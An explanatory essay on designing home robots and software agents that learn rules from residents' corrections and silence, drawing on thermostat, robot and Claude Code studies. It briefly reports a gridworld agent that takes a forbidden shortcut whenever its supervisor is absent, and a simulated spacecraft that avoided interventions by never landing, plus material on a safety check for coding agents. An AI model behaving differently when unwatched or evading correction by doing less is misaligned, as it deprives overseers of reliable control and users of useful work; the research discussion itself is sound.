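The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn. A method that learned only from the takeovers stopped hitting things after 560 steps of driving, while one that also used silence took 1,120. But the takeover-only method ended up weaving, because most of its examples showed a person swerving out of trouble. Its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier than that of the other method, whose smoothness was close to the human driver's.

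The software also needs a way to determine when the trouble began. For the car, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. A fixed window works for a driver with the controls in hand, but a resident may finish her phone call before she gets up to stop the vacuum robot in the study. The software would then count most of the robot's time there as good enough. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found in simulation that late takeovers teach a robot less, especially about how to avoid the error in the first place. Their remedy requires some information from the supervisor about how late she was.

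### Five silent repeats

Suppose a robot starts parking in front of the fridge, and its software gives an even chance that the resident doesn't want this. Suppose also that she never corrects anything she wants. If she corrects each unwanted act with probability q, the usual updating rule gives the chance that the parking is unwanted after n silent repeats:

P(unwanted) = (1 − q)ⁿ / ((1 − q)ⁿ + 1)

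| Chance that she corrects an unwanted act | After 1 silent repeat | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 11% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a robot parks in the same spot five times and someone who corrects 80 per cent of unwanted acts says nothing, their silence is evidence that they don't mind. Someone who corrects only 10 per cent would have to let the robot park there about 76 times to provide as much evidence.

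The value of q can also go out of date. Suppose the resident corrected 80 per cent of unwanted acts in the first month, but by the fifth month she is worn out and corrects only 10 per cent. If the robot still uses 80 per cent, it will be 99.97 per cent sure that she doesn't mind where it parks, when it should be only 63 per cent sure.

The robot will then discount her complaint when she does make one. Suppose she also corrects, by mistake, 2 per cent of the things she does want. With the old figure, five silent repeats followed by one complaint leave only a 1.4 per cent chance that the parking is unwanted, so the software would treat her complaint as a slip. She would have to complain three times in a row to raise that chance above 90 per cent. With the up-to-date figure, a single complaint after the same five repeats raises it to 77 per cent.

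The formula also assumes that she had a separate chance to object to each repeat. If there is an even chance that she was away all week, five silences reduce the probability that the act is unwanted only to about a third, even if she corrects 80 per cent of the unwanted acts she sees.

Researchers do use constants like q. *RLIF* (2023), for example, simulates supervisors who step in with a set probability once the robot's action is bad enough. The researchers acknowledged that real people may not behave this way, and also tested their method with a person supervising a robot as it inserted a peg.

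### What each person lets pass

Silence can mean satisfaction or disappointment, depending on the person. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that allows for both. It describes each trainer by how likely she is to stay silent after an action she thinks is right, how likely she is to do so after one she thinks is wrong, and how often she misjudges an action.

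Suppose a trainer misjudges 5 per cent of actions, and stays silent after 10 per cent of those she thinks are right and 90 per cent of those she thinks are wrong. She will then be silent after 14 per cent of the actions that are actually right and 86 per cent of those that are actually wrong. If the robot's action was equally likely to be right or wrong before she responded, her silence means there is an 86 per cent chance it was wrong. If she instead stayed silent after 90 per cent of the actions she thinks are right and 10 per cent of those she thinks are wrong, her silence would mean there is an 86 per cent chance it was right.

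Loftin and colleagues asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats that appeared at the edges of a screen. After each move, people could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, they usually rewarded right moves but ignored wrong ones, so silence meant disapproval. They usually punished wrong moves and ignored right ones in only six sessions. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring the rest is common advice. Most paid online workers responded to both kinds of move, but silence still meant approval in only 4 of their 519 sessions.

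Software can learn what a trainer's silence means during training. Once her explicit responses have established the right move in some situations, it can check how often she was silent there after right and wrong moves, then use that to interpret her silence elsewhere. With real trainers, a version that did this learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for one that ignored silence.

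In one simulation, misreading a trainer's silence was worse than ignoring it. The trainer mostly punished, so her silence tended to mean approval. Software that interpreted it that way needed 11 responses on average to learn the task, while software that ignored silence needed 37. Software that treated her silence as disapproval failed in most runs.

The volunteers had come to train something, so their habits may not carry over to homes. Residents seem to be quiet most of the time, whatever the machine does. The older adults who lived with Alexa reacted aloud to only about 14 per cent of its errors and rarely thanked it. If a robot relied on spoken reactions at that rate and heard none after repeating an act five times, the chance that the act was unwanted would fall only from 50 to 32 per cent.

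Silence also depends on how much effort a correction takes. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include this in a model of when people step in:

P(she steps in) = Φ(gain − c)

The chance that a resident steps in to correct the robot is Φ(gain − c). The gain is how much better her own action would be than the one she expects from the robot, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With a gain of 1, she steps in 84 per cent of the time if c is 0 and 16 per cent of the time if c is 2. If an act had an even chance of being unwanted and she stays silent through five repeats, the chance that she minds is about 0.01 per cent when c is 0 and 30 per cent when c is 2. A robot that assumed the same c for a paralysed resident as for her carer would mistake much of the resident's silence for approval.

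Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm putting a block through a hole. The model predicted when they would step in better than a plain neural network did. But the researchers themselves set c, the difficulty of stepping in, for each task, so the robot would not have detected it if stepping in had become harder. They also assumed that people know what the robot is about to do, but someone who trusts it too much expects it to do well, sees little to gain by stepping in and does nothing.

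A trainer's habits can change even within one session. In one of the volunteer studies by Loftin and colleagues, people changed their pattern of responses in about 15 per cent of sessions. One participant rewarded the dog for every right move at first, then only occasionally as it improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes gradually reducing praise in this way as a sensible way to save the trainer effort. Silence after a good action then becomes more common because the training is working. The model of fixed habits doesn't allow for this, and months at home leave far more time for habits to change. Feedback to Cobot, for instance, fell over its five months.

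A robot could sometimes use rules it already knows to detect that a resident has started correcting it less. If she has banned it from the study and says nothing when it strays in while she is sitting there, her silence is evidence of this change, and the robot should also give less weight to her silence about other things, such as the fridge.

### When nobody is there

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which a simulated agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, and nothing if the supervisor is away. An agent that maximises its points will take the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away. The designers wanted it to take the long way round every time, and suggested random inspections as one remedy.

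It is harder to say what a robot should do in an empty home. The Swiss participants who ran their Roombas while they were out did so because the noise bothered them, so they wanted the robot to behave differently when nobody was there. But a person who doesn't want a robot on her bed presumably doesn't want it there while she is at work either. Nobody can correct the robot while everyone is out, so the lack of correction doesn't help it tell these cases apart.

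The cautious approach is to record that no feedback was available, instead of recording approval. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, point out that when a human supervisor leaves, the task stays the same and only the feedback disappears. Their agent first tries to get feedback on each action, and assumes the worst outcome if it never can. In their example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never observe which. It therefore takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the treasure.

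Applied strictly in a home, this would stop a robot from doing harmless chores just because nobody had ever watched it do them. The robot could avoid this problem by asking. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can accept a penalty to see its reward, for example by pressing a button that turns monitoring on. Once it knows where the reward is, its best plan is to go there without taking the penalty. A robot could similarly ask whether it may clean the bedroom while everyone is out, and stop asking once it had an answer.

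### Avoiding correction by doing less

A robot that tries only to avoid corrections may learn to do nothing useful. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this with a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stepped in when it descended too fast near the ground. The spacecraft learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. A robot vacuum could similarly avoid corrections by staying on its charger.

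Pronovost and colleagues conclude that avoiding interventions is enough to learn a task only when the supervisor's interventions rule out nearly everything except doing it well. Their remedy is to penalise the robot for each intervention and for departing from its original behaviour. With both penalties, it learned to land. The original behaviour can be far from ideal, but it has to contain some useful information about the task. The researchers tested the method only with simulated supervisors.

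Lee, Atrash and colleagues, in *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to be near people*, report a related problem with Astro, Amazon's home robot. A feature called Hangout sends Astro to wait near people in case they want company or help. Every 30 minutes, the first version chose the room where people had used the robot most at that time of day. People mostly use a robot where they find it, so waiting in the kitchen led to more use there, which raised the kitchen's count and kept the robot in that room. Astro ended up in the same one or two rooms.

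The software treated a lack of use in other rooms as a lack of demand, even though people there had hardly had the chance to use the robot. They also had little reason to correct it. Customers liked having Astro near them instead of on its charger, but said it sometimes waited in empty rooms, where nobody was present to correct it.

The second version chose rooms at random, with better odds for those where people had used the robot more:

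P(room) = (1 − e) × (uses in that room ÷ uses in all rooms) + e ÷ N

N is the number of rooms, and e, between 0 and 1, sets how much the robot explores. Suppose e is 0.2 and a home has five rooms, with 40 uses in the kitchen, 10 in the living room and none in the others. The robot chooses the kitchen 68 per cent of the time, the living room 20 per cent and each of the others 4 per cent. If e were zero, it would never try the other three.

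The formula weakens the loop but doesn't remove it, because it counts uses without dividing them by visits. If people used the robot 40 times in 400 visits to the kitchen and 3 times in 10 visits to the study, the formula would strongly favour the kitchen, even though people used the robot three times as often per visit in the study.

Twelve employees who worked on Astro tried both versions at home, each for at least a week, but because of technical problems and dropouts, only five provided robot data and six gave opinions. The robot detected people in 36 of the 314 hours (11 per cent) when participants said they were at home with the first version, and in 54 of 302 hours (18 per cent) with the second. The share rose in all five homes, and participants were more satisfied with the second version.

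It is hard to tell how much of this came from the new formula, because the second version also left empty rooms, stayed where it found people, and turned its head from side to side to look for them. Turning its head would have helped it detect people who were in the room anyway. Everyone also used the first version before the second. In another version of the paper, *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*, the researchers call the trial "akin to a preliminary study".

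The new version still depended on silence in one respect, because Astro stayed once it detected someone, and a person who wanted to be alone had to send it away. Lee and colleagues describe direct corrections, such as telling the robot never to wait in the office, as the most reliable way to learn what people want. But direct corrections take effort, and the new version relied instead on predicting and detecting where people were.

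### When silence is good evidence

The best argument for learning from silence is that ignoring it also distorts what a robot learns, because corrections come mostly from moments when something went wrong, as with the weaving car. A robot that ignored silence would also have to keep asking about things that people had watched it do many times without objecting.

When people are paying attention, their silence can be a very reliable sign that a robot is doing a task correctly, but it is less reliable when the robot is worse at the task. In the laboratory experiment with coloured shapes, where people watched every attempt, the reported error rates imply that only about 1 per cent of the competent robot's uncorrected attempts were on course to fail. The figure for the worse robot was about 26 per cent, because it failed more often and people let a larger share of its failures pass.

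The supervisor also has to be reasonably strict and consistent. When Spencer and colleagues simulated a supervisor who almost never stepped in, the robot learned very little. With one who judged similar situations very differently, the robot's performance stopped improving early. The person who supervised the real car was told to be as consistent as possible, which would be hard for a family.

Silence is good evidence that a person is happy with what a robot did if they were watching, could have seen a fault and easily corrected it, and still correct other faults. A woman sitting in the kitchen while her robot unloads the dishwasher may meet all of these conditions. If she stopped it yesterday for stacking the bowls badly and says nothing about the cups today, she is probably happy with the cups. Her silence is much weaker evidence about the baking tin the robot put at the back of a cupboard,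 because she may not look for the tin until the weekend.

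## Designing systems that learn constraints from the people they live with

### A thermostat that learned from its owners

Few household robots learn from corrections, but a thermostat that does, the Nest, went on sale in October 2011. It recorded each temperature change people made, and after about a week it had built a schedule from these changes, which it kept adjusting. Anyone who turned the dial to correct the temperature was therefore also training the thermostat, whether or not they meant to.

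Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had used the first version of the thermostat. One household had given it up, and the others had used it for one to nine months. One man was happy with his in February 2012 but by August was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and the family had turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat then lowered the temperature every day. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said.

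The Nest detected the correction but misjudged how broadly to apply it. Nine participants said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said it didn't learn well. Most participants were keen on technology, so other households might have had more trouble.

*How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) tested a system that proposed thermostat schedules instead of learning them silently. For 12 weeks, 36 households either let a Nest thermostat learn their schedule, programmed it by hand, or programmed it by hand with suggestions. The suggestions came in an email that showed three schedules beside the current one, and households could accept one with a click or edit it first. Eight of the 13 homes that received suggestions adopted a new schedule. As a group, these 13 homes saved 12.4 per cent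 more energy than the homes where the Nest learned the schedule, and 4.7 per cent more than those that programmed it without suggestions.

This shows that people will approve and edit rules a machine proposes. It is weaker evidence that their approval improved the rules, because the suggestions were designed to save energy and used extra sensors to detect when people were home, while the Nest mostly copied settings people had chosen for comfort.

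The other design choices have had less testing:

| Design choice | Best test so far |
|---|---|
| Show at once what the robot understood | Laboratory, in a related form |
| Ask about scope | Laboratory |
| Keep a readable list of rules that people can edit | 12 weeks in homes, with thermostat schedules |
| Ask again when a rule is old or the home has changed | None, so an inference |
| Tighten safety rules quickly and loosen them only on request | None in homes, so an inference |
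| Ask about workarounds and early stops | None, so an inference |
| Give each person different permissions | None, so an inference |

### Repeating the correction back

People stop correcting a machine in ways that seem to have no effect, as happened with the baking robot. A robot could avoid this by immediately stating the rule it has stored, such as "I'll stay out of the study until five today." The resident can then reply that she meant every day.

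When a robot confirms that it has learned something, it should say what it learned. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people taught a household robot about everyday objects while tidying a laboratory furnished as a home. The participants wore smart glasses that shared their view with the robot. When the robot said "Okay, I've remembered it", one participant objected that it hadn't said what it had remembered. Hu and colleagues recommend that the robot state the object, the fact and any qualification, such as "usually", and offer an immediate way to undo what it has remembered. They haven't tested this recommendation.

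A robot's questions can also show a person what it has already learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes a method that favours questions that do this and also get the robot useful information. For example, a person asked "Should I avoid the rug even when I'm not carrying anything?" can infer that the robot already avoids the rug when it is carrying something. In two laboratory studies with a robot arm, the researchers compared this method with one that chose questions only for the information the robot would gain.

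Having the robot repeat every correction aloud would get tedious, and it wouldn't prove that the robot will act on the rule. In the thermostat trial, one household accepted the most energy-saving schedule, but an error stopped it from taking effect, and nobody noticed until the final interview. The robot should therefore also tell the resident the first time it applies a new rule, especially if the resident would otherwise have to remember to check.

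### Once or always

The family with the pregnant visitor needed a way to tell the thermostat that the change was temporary. Yang and Newman propose *exception flagging*, in which the system learns from people's behaviour as usual but lets them mark what it should ignore. A "just this once" button would take almost no effort, but they point out that people may not know at the time that something is an exception. They didn't test the idea.

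The robot could instead ask about the scope of a correction. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish between asking a person to label an example, asking for a demonstration and asking about a feature of the task. The last is the closest to a question about scope, such as "Does it matter what time it is?" According to Georgia Tech, 72 per cent of participants called feature questions the smartest. This figure measures people's impressions of the questions, not how much a robot would learn from the answers.

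When a robot asks its questions also matters. Each participant in the *EgoAsk* study taught the robot in three ways, by volunteering information, answering questions while tidying, and answering questions afterwards. People felt more need to reconstruct what they had been doing when they were asked afterwards (5.3 out of 7, compared with 3.6 during the task). They rated questions during the task as more disruptive (3.2 compared with 2.3), though the evidence for this difference was weaker. Of the 18 participants, 11 most liked being asked during the task, five preferred being asked afterwards, and two preferred to teach unprompted.

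The system was sometimes slow, and one participant had moved on to other objects while it was still asking about the first. A robot should therefore check that a question still makes sense before asking it. If the resident sends it out of her home office during a phone call, it should wait until she hangs up and then remind her what happened: "You sent me out while you were on the phone. Should I stay out during all your calls?"

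### A list of rules people can read

Nest owners could see and edit the schedule their thermostat had learned, and several did. One removed a lot of small temperature changes from the schedule. Another found that his schedule was "all over the map" after a week of playing with the dial, so he erased it and limited himself to three changes a day, which gave the thermostat less to learn from.

A robot could keep a similar list in ordinary sentences. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a language model that interviews a person in a limited number of messages, then writes a numbered list of rules for a home robot. The model's instructions give "Always serve drinks cold, never hot" as an example of a clear rule. That rule is easy to check, but someone who asked for cold drinks in July may want hot tea in January. Each entry should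 also include the person's original words, the date and any reason given, because language models that repeatedly rewrite their notes tend to lose the conditions under which a rule applies.

In the 12-week trial, editing helped people adapt the system's suggestions. Four homes changed a schedule before accepting it, one because of a fish tank the system had no information about. But Nest owners paid less attention to their schedules once they got used to them. If a robot relied on people to check its whole list of rules regularly, many rules would probably go unchecked. It could instead show people only new rules, and old ones that are about to affect something important.

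Editing should also have no hidden effects. The man who had erased his schedule later deleted some temporary changes the Nest had stored, and it stopped learning from him. He never found out why and thought it was probably his fault.

### When the home changes

A person's reason for a rule can disappear while the rule stays in force. In the trial, a woman called Amy chose the most comfortable of the suggested schedules because her husband was at home all summer with an injury. If the system had stored that reason, it could have asked her in the autumn whether he had recovered.

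People may also work against a rule without realising it exists. Another participant, Liz, accepted a schedule that let her home warm up to 83°F (28°C), which was higher than she expected. Whenever she noticed this, she turned the temperature down, but it didn't occur to her to check the schedule. She told the researchers she would have liked an email pointing out that she kept overriding the schedule and suggesting a cooler setting.

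It is probably better for a robot to ask about a rule after people override it than at fixed intervals. A robot with 20 rules that checked each one every month would ask 240 questions a year, and checking every six months would still mean 40. If it waited until people had overridden a rule three times, it would ask only when it already had evidence of a problem.

A robot can't learn from overrides that a no-go zone is out of date, because people have nothing to override when the robot stays away. For a zone around a rug, the robot could ask whether the zone is still needed once its camera shows that the rug is gone. A robot without a camera could ask once a year.

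### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

If someone stops a robot from carrying a knife past a child, the robot should avoid doing so from then on without waiting for a second correction. It should relax this rule only when someone with the authority to do so tells it to. It shouldn't relax the rule just because no one objects, since even after repeating an action five times without being corrected, a robot can still be quite unsure of what a tired resident wants.

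The argument for this asymmetry is that some mistakes are worse than others. If breaking a vase is 100 times as bad as leaving the carpet around it dirty, the robot should stay away whenever it has more than about a 1 per cent chance of breaking the vase.

But a restriction made after one bad experience can last too long. One Nest owner was working at home when the thermostat registered the house as empty and let the temperature rise to about 80°F. He turned off the feature responsible. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, and he regretted turning the feature off. He still left it off because he suspected it would go wrong again.

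A robot that tightened its rules after every correction would become steadily less useful. It should do this only for harms that are serious or hard to undo, while its rules about noise or neatness can loosen or tighten as evidence comes in. The robot should also tell people what it has stopped doing, because otherwise they won't know there is a restriction to lift.

### Asking about workarounds and early stops

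A man with a Nest thermostat walked past it once an hour for six hours so that it would register that he was home. Its motion sensor could detect him, but the thermostat couldn't infer that he was walking past just to trigger it. Robots similarly detect shut doors and raised coffee tables without recognizing why people shut or raised them.

A robot can look for patterns in its own log. If someone has stopped it after 15 minutes on four days in a row, it could ask them whether the problem was the noise, the time of day or something else. No study has tested this, although Liz's wish for an email about her overrides suggests that some people would welcome it.

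When a person stops a robot early, it is better for the robot to ask why than to assume the person is complaining. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the Claude model to sort 500,000 interruptions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by apparent reason. In 32 per cent, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 14 per cent, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Similarly, a person may stop a robot vacuum because the floor already looks clean enough.

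The main drawback is the loss of privacy. To recognise a raised coffee table as a workaround, a robot would have to observe people's behaviour and ask about it. Some people would find this intrusive, as the Atlanta participants found the idea of logging, and someone may have shut a door to avoid being observed. Asking only about stops and blocked paths that the robot records anyway would be less intrusive.

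### Permissions for each person

Yang and Newman interviewed a father who didn't want his Nest thermostat to learn from the rest of his family, because he thought they set the temperature unnecessarily high or low and forgot to adjust it before going out. He programmed it by hand instead, which stopped it from learning from anyone, including him.

A robot could record who made each rule and give people different permissions. Anyone, including a guest, should be able to stop it or restrict it temporarily. The robot could let only residents make a restriction permanent, and only a particular adult lift a safety rule.

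This requires the robot to recognise people reliably, and whoever sets up the permissions would gain some power over everyone else. In 18 of the 19 Nest households, the main user was a man, who had generally bought and installed the device. In the later trial, a man called Patrick chose the most energy-saving schedule, and his wife came home to find the house quite warm. Patrick then lowered the temperature. With permissions that only he could change, her comfort would have depended on his agreement. People should therefore be able to correct anything that affects them directly, even if they didn't set up the robot.

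### When a question is worth asking

The main objection to these designs is that questions, confirmations and reviews add to the effort that makes people give up on robots. Nobody seems to have measured how many questions a household robot can ask over several months before people stop answering, but studies of other systems offer some guidance.

In *Exploring Context-Aware Mental Health Self-Tracking Using Multimodal Smart Speakers in Home Environments*, Lim, Koh and colleagues (2024) put a smart speaker in the homes of 20 people with mild depressive symptoms for four weeks. The speaker asked them to complete a short survey about once an hour, ten hours a day. People answered more often when it asked at a change in activity, such as when a noisy room went quiet or someone turned on a light. But its repetitive conversation lowered their expectations.

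In *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a smart speaker spent a week asking 40 students in dormitories whether it was a good time to talk. Their answers depended on how busy they were, their mood, whether they were coming or going, and what their roommate was doing. A robot could detect some of these things, though mood would be difficult.

People may also keep answering after the questions have become a burden. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* compared people who were asked to report on their lives a few times a day with people who were asked many times a day. Those asked more often felt clearly more burdened, but they answered 68 per cent of the requests, compared with 71 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, so owners of a household robot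 might be less patient.

Frequent questions can also make people answer carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, a coding agent that asked permission before acting. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so ordinary users may be more careful. But the decline suggests that each question can make the answers to later ones less reliable.

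A simple rule can take account of all this. The robot should ask if

a × p × H × n > c

Here p is the chance that the robot's current guess is wrong, H is the harm each time it acts on a wrong guess, and n is the average number of times it would do so before the person corrected it. The chance that the person answers the robot's question carefully is a, and c is the burden of the question, including the interruption.

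Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the robot has misunderstood a rule, each resulting mistake costs the resident two minutes, and a question costs her one minute. If she corrects 80 per cent of mistakes, the robot will make an average of 1.25 before she puts it right. If she corrects only 10 per cent, it will make ten. The left side of the rule gives the minutes that a question would save her:

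| How often she answers carefully | If she corrects 80% of mistakes | If she corrects 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.75 | 6 |
| 17% of the time | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| 5% of the time | 0.04 | 0.3 |

The robot should ask the question only where the table shows more than one minute. It doesn't need to ask somebody who readily corrects it, because she will soon fix the mistake anyway. Asking is most useful with somebody who has largely stopped correcting the robot, as long as she still pays attention to its questions. The robot should therefore save its questions for mistakes that are serious or that people would be slow to correct.

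Engineers have already built parts of this rule into robots. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) shows that a robot should stop asking when the burden of even its best question would outweigh the value of the information. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets the penalty for interrupting highest just after a question, then lowers it steadily to a minimum. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) favours questions that people can answer easily, which also reduces wrong answers. But these methods value a question by how much it reduces the robot's uncertainty, not by how much harm it prevents. If a robot is equally unsure where a mug belongs and whether a dish is safe in the oven, they could rate the two questions as equally valuable.

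Questions can also spare people some of the effort of working out what a robot still needs to know, and the worry of leaving something out. In the *EgoAsk* study, this effort and worry fell from 4.7 out of 7 to 2.7 when the robot asked during the task, though overall workload was about the same whether people volunteered information or answered questions. These scores came after one round with five objects, so people might feel differently after six months of questions.

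### Software agents with standing instructions

Software agents that keep memories and follow standing instructions face many of the same problems, and they have far more users than household robots that learn. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. By June 2026, about half of its command-line users had written a standing rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. People tired of a robot's questions might similarly give it blanket permission, which would be worse than a few unanswered questions.

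Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. This must be partly because a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, a robot would probably get more useful answers by asking how to tidy the nursery than by asking permission to pick up each toy.

Anthropic has replaced most of these permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment. The check ignores the broadest standing permissions. It never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, and users can add others to the list. To take one of these actions, users have to turn off the check or run the command themselves. This resembles the proposal that robots should loosen safety rules only on explicit request. But Anthropic was making the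 case for its own product, and the experiment didn't test the list of forbidden actions separately.

Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two findings are compatible because the first compares people with different amounts of experience and the second follows one company over time.

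The lessons about memory carry over most directly because home robots and software agents can both store rules as text. People need to be able to read and correct those rules.

The lessons about fatigue are less certain. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so they could easily see 50 requests in one day. A robot that asked two questions a week would take almost six months to reach 50, and people might stay attentive for longer. But a coding agent's users generally chose the tool and are already at a screen, while a robot has to question people who are cooking or putting a child to bed, some of whom never wanted it in the house.

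Mistakes are also easier to undo in software. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agent actions on its public API are irreversible. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a robot can't restore a bowl it has broken. The robot should therefore ask before handling something fragile in an unfamiliar way, even when an equally uncertain coding agent could reasonably go ahead and let the user check the result.
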